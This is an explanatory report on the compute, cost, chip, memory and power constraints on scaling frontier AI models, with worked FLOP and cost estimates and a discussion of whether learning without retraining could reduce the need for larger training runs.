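# Compute and capital limits on scaling frontier AI models, and whether learning without retraining could ease them

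## What does scaling a frontier model mean, and what does it use up?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text (often images too) and produce text one small piece at a time. Scaling such a model means building a successor with a bigger network, more training data and, above all, more computation. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better processors.

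### One model from start to finish

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), notes that commercial developers tend to leave the details of training out of their technical reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek discloses more. Its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months, by the company's own estimate, and DeepSeek (2026) describes the model in enough detail to follow it through every stage of training.

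V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. These are essentially its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. Everything the model can do without help from its input depends on them. Training means finding good values for them.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The pretraining loss is the average penalty for bad predictions, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were guessing among seven equally likely tokens. According to the *International AI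 Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet at following instructions.

DeepSeek then trained a specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics and coding, by fine-tuning the base model on suitable examples and then applying reinforcement learning (RL). In its version of RL, the model produces several answers to one problem, a checker or a second model scores them, and the update makes the better answers in the group more likely. Finally, the company trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour, a technique called distillation. All of these steps change the weights.

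After training, the weights don't change. At inference, when someone uses the model, the network processes the user's text and produces one token, the program adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats. If the model seems to pick up a user's preferences along the way, it does so because of the text in its input. This is in-context learning, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as "example learning without parameter training".

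### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. To process a token, a network uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token at inference. Training needs more because the program must also work backwards through the network after each prediction to find how each weight contributed to the error. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, this backward pass takes two matrix multiplications in every layer, each as big as the one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. Together they add 4N FLOP per token to the original 2N, so training on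 D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Both approximations go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that total by the speed of the hardware gives the training time, as the research group EleutherAI explains in its guide. If each chip sustains, for example, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips finish in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. The finished model then needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

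Producing 30 billion answers takes as much compute as the training run. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference (6N operations versus 2N, for a model with N parameters), so inference catches up with training once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens as its training data held. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates which model minimises the sum of the two. Heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more text. Meta's Llama 3 8B, an extreme case in the comparison by van Duijn and colleagues, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

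The approximations need two corrections for current models. Many of them, including V4-Pro, have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing network sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, and the formula should use the smaller number. Its pretraining then comes to 6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have taken about 33 times as much compute with every parameter active. The design doesn't reduce memory use in the same way, because the hardware still has to hold all the blocks.

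The formula also needs correcting for long inputs, because it leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model calculates that attention takes as much arithmetic in training as everything else combined once a text has eight times as many tokens as the network is wide, or around 64,000 tokens for a large model. At inference, long inputs also take up memory, because the model stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it can reuse text it has already processed. In an example from the same chapter, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes up 8 gigabytes. DeepSeek redesigned attention in V4 to reduce both the arithmetic and the memory. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Long inputs matter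 for learning without retraining, because methods that leave the weights unchanged tend to give the model more text to process instead.

### Why each improvement costs a multiple of the last

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that these curves were power laws. In their fit, the loss is proportional to C to the power of −0.05 when developers make the best use of the training compute C. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%.

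Because the exponent is so small, cutting the loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, times the compute. Three such cuts would lower a loss of 3.0 to 2.19 and take about 550 times the compute. If the cuts are instead equal in absolute size, each one takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Going from 3.0 to 2.7 takes about 8 times the compute, from 2.7 to 2.4 about 11 times, and from 2.4 to 2.1 about 14 times.

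Researchers disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues thought most of it should go into bigger networks, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for a tenfold budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier work's use of one fixed schedule for adjusting the size of the weight updates in all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

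Their formula for the loss also has a floor:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are penalties for having a finite network and finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants were inaccurate, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit agrees with the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied 70. With that ratio and their constants, the formula gives the following.

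| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (6ND) | Predicted loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above it, but the improvement is less than half as large. Halving the distance to the floor takes roughly 50 times the compute, or about two and a half years of fivefold annual growth. The lower rows are somewhat doubtful because the largest models behind the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the standard error on the floor alone (0.03) is half the distance that remains in the last row.

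RL seems to behave similarly. Microsoft AI (2026) describes log-linear gains for its model MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of RL steps, which would mean the score rises by a similar amount each time the number of steps is multiplied by the same factor. None of these curves measures how useful a given fall in loss is, and a small fall may come with a large change in what a model can do.

### The inputs

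Compute is shorthand for several things a developer has to obtain together. Chips do the arithmetic. Memory holds the weights and the KV cache, and its speed helps determine how fast a model can answer. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that generation speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Power runs the chips and the equipment that cools them. Data has to grow along with the network if the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues holds. Time goes into building the chips and data centres, and into the training run, which ties up its chips for weeks or months. All of this now takes very large sums of money, most of it spent before the model has earned anything.

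### Four kinds of updating

People use "retraining" loosely, which causes confusion in arguments about compute. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists continual fine-tuning and access to external databases together as ways to keep a model current "without repeating the full pre-training process". Both avoid pretraining, but only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the two have different costs and limits. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts methods by when a change happens, where the system stores it and what drives it. The first two criteria are enough to separate four cases.

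Repeating pretraining means training again from newly initialized weights, usually in a larger network and with more data, which uses the full 6ND of compute. Historically, most of the growth in training compute has gone into this.

Further training of an existing base model keeps adjusting its weights, whether with new text, fine-tuning or RL. Each training token takes the same 6N FLOP, but there can be far fewer tokens. For the model in the worked example, another 10 billion tokens would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the original run. RL can take much more compute than that, since the model first has to generate its answers, at 2N FLOP per token. A popular way to reduce the resources needed is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, often with less than 1% as many parameters. This only reduces the compute per token from about 6N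 to about 4N FLOP, because the frozen weights are still used in the forward pass and in carrying the error backwards.

Further training can also damage a model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models of 1 to 7 billion parameters lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension over successive rounds of fine-tuning. They also cite a fairly simple remedy for continued pretraining, which is to mix a little of the old data into the new and raise the learning rate again at the start. This kept the damage close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion parameters.

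Test-time training updates a small part of the weights while the model is in use. One method in the survey, TTT-E2E, keeps training on next-token prediction as a long text comes in, so the text's content ends up in the weights. This is a borderline case of learning without retraining, because it needs no new training run but does need backward passes during use. To keep the changes, the operator has to store separate altered weights for each user or task.

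Retraining-free methods leave the model's shared weights unchanged. They instead change its input or the software around it, by adding instructions, worked examples, notes that the system saves and looks up later, or a library of small programs. For example, Hou and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent that writes code for each skill it works out in its environment and stores the code for reuse. These methods add no training compute, but each extra token in the input takes about 2N more FLOP unless a KV cache already covers it. Letting a model reason for longer is also retraining-free, but the benefit usually ends with the query unless the result is saved.

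Limits on chips, power, data and capital most directly constrain repeated pretraining at ever larger scale. Retraining-free methods avoid these pretraining runs, so some people see them as a way around the limits. The question is whether an existing base model can keep improving through context, memory and examples fast enough to make the next, much larger pretraining run less necessary, or whether inference would use up most of the resources saved on training.

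## What does a frontier model cost to develop, and how fast is the cost rising?

Developers seldom publish what a model cost them, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. Most of these cover only the final training run, which produces the weights the developer releases. Estimators usually add the value the hardware lost during the run to the price of the electricity. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) explains this method step by step and applies it to 41 models.

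### Estimating the cost of a training run

The calculation begins with the purchase price of the chips, the servers that hold them and the network that connects them. This equipment outlasts the run, so it would be wrong to charge all of it to one model. But it does lose value, mostly because newer chips do more work for the same money. Cottier and colleagues therefore set the rate of depreciation equal to the rate at which chips were improving, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its price after one year. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately

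V × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the server and the network. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the value decays (0.14 × ln 10). Accountants call this amortizing the hardware.

The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 17 days used about 4.2 million chip-hours. If V is $40,000, the developer needs $400 million of equipment, but the run uses up only about $6 million of its value. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million and the training $40 million. The $40 million is the better measure of what the model cost, but somebody had to invest the $800 million before training could start.

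On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy in the study, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%. (Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of what the chips' components cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.)

A second way to estimate the cost is to multiply the chip-hours by what cloud companies charge per hour. This gives estimates about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think these estimates are too high for most frontier models, because the developers usually own their chips or have private rental agreements. Still, the two methods give very similar estimates of how fast the cost is growing.

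By the first method, the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Each of the 41 models was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. (A summary on Epoch AI's website, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), counts 45.) The cost estimates for Google's models are less certain because Google trained them on its own chips, called TPUs, and the researchers had to estimate what these cost to make. Without the TPU models, the growth rate rises to about 3-fold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4's cost at 2.4-fold a year, the researchers projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

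Epoch AI now gives a higher rate. In its November 2026 figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, training compute rises fivefold, and AI chips' performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. These figures are consistent, because five times the compute on chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar costs 5/1.49, or about 3.4, times as much. That doesn't prove any of them right, and they cover different periods, with the compute trend starting in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Performance per dollar has also risen unevenly, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

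If the figures are about right, better chips account for only a quarter of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the rest has to come from bigger budgets.

### The costliest known run

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. The depreciation method gives the same total, including roughly $40 million for electricity.

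The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it looks, because both start from the same 246 million hours. Epoch AI estimated that figure from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since Grok 3. If the figure is wrong, both results are wrong by about the same factor.

Dividing the compute by the cost gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have cost around $10 million. The largest model in the earlier table of predicted losses, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $120 million, and a further hundredfold increase in compute would raise the cost to $12 billion. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year would take more than eleven years to offset that increase.

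Grok 4 cost about 12 times as much as GPT-4. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost over time and finds that it rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026, after adjusting for inflation. Both published growth rates imply a much larger rise over that period, but they fit much better if the comparison ends at Grok 4's release.

| Growth since GPT-4 (March 2023) | Costliest known run | At 2.4-fold a year | At 3.5-fold a year |
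|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 | 12-fold | 8-fold | 19-fold |
| By July 2026 | 12-fold | 18-fold | 65-fold |

The record rose about 2.9-fold a year up to Grok 4, a rate between the two trends, and then did not rise in the following twelve months. Either no developer released a model with a more expensive training run in that time, or one did but disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the cost.

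Secrecy is a plausible explanation. Poleg notes that the cost estimates cover only a subset of models, and the data on closed models are thin. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP labels its figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 "low-precision". Epoch AI inferred the figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores. It gives no figure for GPT-4.1, but judges that the model must be above the threshold because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

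Missing data could explain why the record has fallen below the 2.4-fold trend. A single undisclosed run costing about $740 million would have put it back on trend by July 2026. That is only 1.5 times the cost of Grok 4, so some developer may well have spent that much.

 

The faster, 3.5-fold trend would require a much larger run, costing about $2.6 billion and using some 1.3 billion H100-hours at Grok 4's hourly cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips had the combined capacity of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The run would have used a third of that capacity for more than three months. OpenAI could have done this only by diverting chips from its users and experiments. Missing data can therefore easily explain the shortfall against the older trend, but the faster trend remains unconfirmed for the most expensive runs.

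### What the rest of the development budget buys

Developing a model costs much more than its final training run. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of staff and the rest of the computing used in development for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that all development, including the final run, took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run alone. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. If development took about 2.2 times the compute of the final run, which is near the middle of the assumed range, the final run accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the total.

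The share may be smaller now. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI compared those accounts with press reports about Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
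| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and development (R&D) | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |

The Anthropic column is the least certain because it relies on the company's "optimistic" projections, which the news site The Information reported in December 2025. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, treating the other 60% of revenue as the cost of running the models.

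R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies. These figures don't list final training runs separately, but their share can be roughly estimated from other models' runs. A run as expensive as Grok 4's would have been 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute spending for the year. A pretraining run the size of V4-Pro's, at $10 million, would have been 7% of MiniMax's and 5% of Z.ai's. The true shares could be higher, since a company may train several models in a year and Anthropic's runs may have cost more than Grok 4's.

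According to Cottier and colleagues, the rest goes to experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. This includes the cost of the hundreds of test models used to develop Chinchilla and the specialist models used to develop V4-Pro.

Many researchers now use some of the research compute to run coding agents, which are models that write and test software with little supervision. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of these agents about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay.

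If a developer retrains less often, each final training run it skips saves less than half of the development budget, unless the developer also skips the experiments that prepare for that run.

### What whole companies spend

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. He estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI started from a higher level, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026.

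Anthropic's accounts are public because it plans to list its shares, and they show an abrupt recent rise in costs. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and more than that in the third quarter alone.

Some of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic said it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This spending and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Part of the growth in spending therefore reflects Anthropic's urgent need for chips,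 and the number of chips it used must have grown more slowly than its spending.

These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as the cost of developing models. Serving customers took about 40% of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, and it may well take more now that the company earns almost four times as much in a quarter as it did in all of 2025. Even if only a third of the third-quarter spending went to R&D, that would be more than $3 billion in three months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

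### Why existing capabilities get cheaper at the same time

While frontier models became more expensive to develop, the price of a given level of performance fell sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

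One of Roodman and Bye's examples is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

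The rate depends a lot on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

Two readers raised good objections in the article's comments. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have made large losses, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices, though they can't have been a large part. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was about 3% of its revenue, and even selling at half of cost would lower prices by a factor of two only once, while prices have been falling 13-fold every year. Another reader, Mira, argued that open-ended work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and expected its full cost to fall much more slowly. That seems right, and benchmark prices don't include those extra costs.

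The rising and falling trends are compatible because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye hold performance fixed and measure the price of using a model. The training estimates measure the cost of making the most expensive models of each year, whose performance keeps rising. When chips or software improve, the leading companies both offer last year's performance for less and put the savings, along with new money, into more capable models. Each further step on a scaling curve takes several times as much compute as the one before.

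Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. They account for a 1.49-fold fall a year, which leaves an almost ninefold fall to other causes, such as smaller models that match older, larger ones, more efficient software and thinner profit margins. There is also some direct evidence that chips are doing more useful work per operation. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

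Cheap imitation also pressures developers to keep spending. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a company stopped improving its models, its customers could soon run comparable ones at home instead of paying for them.

Lower prices don't necessarily reduce total spending on inference either, because people use more of it when it gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Something similar happened at Anthropic between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue, but customers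 used so much more that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

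## Which physical inputs are scarce?

Other AI developers besides Anthropic also struggled to find chips in 2026. Rents for AI chips rose when they would normally have fallen, and the largest cloud company sold most of its capacity more than a year ahead. Several shortages caused this. Developers need chips, memory, power and text, and the supply of each grows at a different rate. Extra hardware can also speed up training only up to a point, because many of the steps must happen in sequence.

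### Rents and order books

The hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, and on the depreciation schedule that Cottier and colleagues used, a chip would lose 28% of its value in a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes high prices in early 2026, with almost no GPUs left.

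In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, but its median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Long Yue's *Even Amazon's Cloud Is Short of Power* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the newer B200 rented for $6.01, 40% above its January low. Measuring from that low makes the rise look larger, and the same index of B200 prices had already reached $6.11 in March. By this measure, chips were still scarce in October but no scarcer than in the spring.

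Cloud companies' order books are further evidence of this. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had sold out of capacity for 2026, "largely" sold out for 2027, and sold "a good chunk" of 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Headlines in October 2026 left out these qualifications and said that AWS had sold out into 2028. AWS also keeps some capacity for customers who rent without a long commitment.

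Jassy has an interest in advertising strong demand, but customers' complaints support him. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that some users had trouble renting even ordinary servers on demand, at AWS and elsewhere. Long Yue reports that, according to Prasad Kalyanaraman, the executive in charge of building AWS's AI infrastructure, Amazon assured Jassy in 2023 that the shortage would be over by 2027. Amazon now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 too.

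### Chips and packaging

An AI chip is a package of several components. The logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them hold the data. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies and also assembles the packages, in a process called CoWoS. Since a finished chip needs every component, the scarcest one determines how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic, packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023.

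Packaging was the scarcest of these inputs in late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in that period, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then added capacity, and by late 2025 the four companies were taking 80% to 85% of a larger total. A packaging shortage can therefore ease within about a year.

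Logic chips have been less of a constraint because phones and personal computers use the same advanced production lines. The four AI chip designers needed only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding other customers. This will become harder as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, where AI will take a larger share of capacity. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

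Chip sales reflect all these limits. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chips' performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, which implies that spending on them grew about 1.7-fold a year. The slowdown is not surprising, since a small industry can grow very quickly by taking production capacity from other products. AI chips already use most of the world's CoWoS packaging and nearly all of its HBM, so further growth in those two has to come from new factories.

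Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, while training compute has been growing fivefold. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only if training runs use a larger share of that supply each year, which can't continue indefinitely.

### Memory

As packaging became easier to get, memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates each component's share of total spending on AI chip components. The ranges in brackets show that share when the component's own cost is at the low or high end of its uncertainty and the others stay at their central estimates.

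| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Logic | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Total spending on these components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. All three HBM manufacturers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the bottleneck was likely to last through 2027. The sellout is better evidence of a shortage than the rise in spending, because each chip now carries more memory, which also raises spending. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as its H200.

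Production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to expand, partly because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Manufacturers make HBM by thinning ordinary memory dies, stacking them and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of surviving this process, about 89% of stacks work; at 97% per layer, only about 69% do. HBM also takes considerably more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that switches production to HBM removes more ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM, which raises prices for other buyers. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that higher prices for data-centre components, including memory, added $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

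The alternative is to build new production lines, which takes years and requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for both the lines and the machines at SK Hynix, so the company is short of time rather than money. Such offers also shift the risk of a later glut from the manufacturer to its customers.

Partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz described an even tighter supply, saying that leading memory manufacturers would need three years of output to fill existing orders (Dong Jing, *Top Venture Firm a16z*, 2026). They were launching a fund to invest in AI infrastructure at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

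Scarce memory matters for learning without retraining because long inputs need a large KV cache. At the rate in the earlier example, 8 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, a million tokens would need 1,000 gigabytes, more than the entire memory of three B300s, before counting the model's weights. Better attention designs, such as DeepSeek's, greatly reduce this, but adding context still uses memory, which is the hardest component to buy.

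### Power and sites

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and the rest of the server. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, supplies about 590,000 of them. The local utility has to be able to deliver that power during the hours of the year when homes and other businesses use the most. This may require new power plants, transmission lines and substations, each with its own permits and waiting times.

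Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Ye Zhen's *Strong Forward Demand* (2026) reports Jassy as saying that AWS usually needs to buy servers only a few months ahead. A cloud company therefore has to commit to sites and power long before it commits to most of its chips. If construction falls behind, the chips arrive before the data centre is ready.

In 2026, Amazon put some of its Nvidia GB300 server racks in warehouses because data centres in the United States lacked the power to switch them on, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Internal documents obtained by Business Insider show that the company expected about $5 billion worth of the racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth in each month after that. Amazon calls storing finished racks "best business practice".

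Some storage is unavoidable when deliveries and construction run on different schedules. But Long Yue's account of the same documents suggests a larger problem. An internal AWS dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" tracks congested transmission lines, demands to reduce consumption, and agreements under which Amazon loses its grid allocation if a project misses its deadlines. In West Texas, plumbers and electricians are so scarce that Amazon is paying to house them during the two or three years of construction.

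Amazon's behaviour suggests that chips and power are both scarce, despite TechSpot's headline that "chips are easy to buy, power is not". Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre. It now pays earlier, apparently to stop competitors from getting them. It would have little reason to fill warehouses with chips if it could buy them whenever it liked.

A grid connection doesn't guarantee power at all hours either. Earlier in 2026, the utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to start disconnecting the company's Mississippi data centres at peak times to protect other customers, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

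Forecasters expect data centres' power needs to grow fast worldwide, but not as fast as chip sales. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* reports that the research firm Gartner expects power needs to more than double, from 132 gigawatts now to 290 gigawatts in 2030. Annual electricity use would rise from 565 to 1,200 terawatt-hours. Using 565 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing about 64 gigawatts on average, so the 132 gigawatts presumably refers to peak capacity.

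AI now uses about 175 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 31% of data centres' total. If AI took all of the growth in data centres' electricity use, it would consume about 810 terawatt-hours in 2030, an increase of 47% a year. Operations per watt on AI chips rose about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. If that rate continued, the world's AI computing capacity could grow 1.9-fold a year, whereas it roughly tripled in 2025. Faster efficiency gains would raise this rough estimate, and growth in conventional computing would lower it.

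Some analysts doubt that power is a hard limit, at least in the United States. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity from natural gas or solar within three to five years of deciding to. It expected the power infrastructure for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030. Developers can also spread a run over several regions, so that no single grid has to supply all of it. Epoch AI projected that a frontier training run in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, which is about 0.5% of the country's roughly 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity.

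Developers can also afford expensive electricity. It made up about $40 million of the $490 million cost of training Grok 4, so tripling the price of electricity would have raised the total by only 16%. High prices should attract plenty of new supply.

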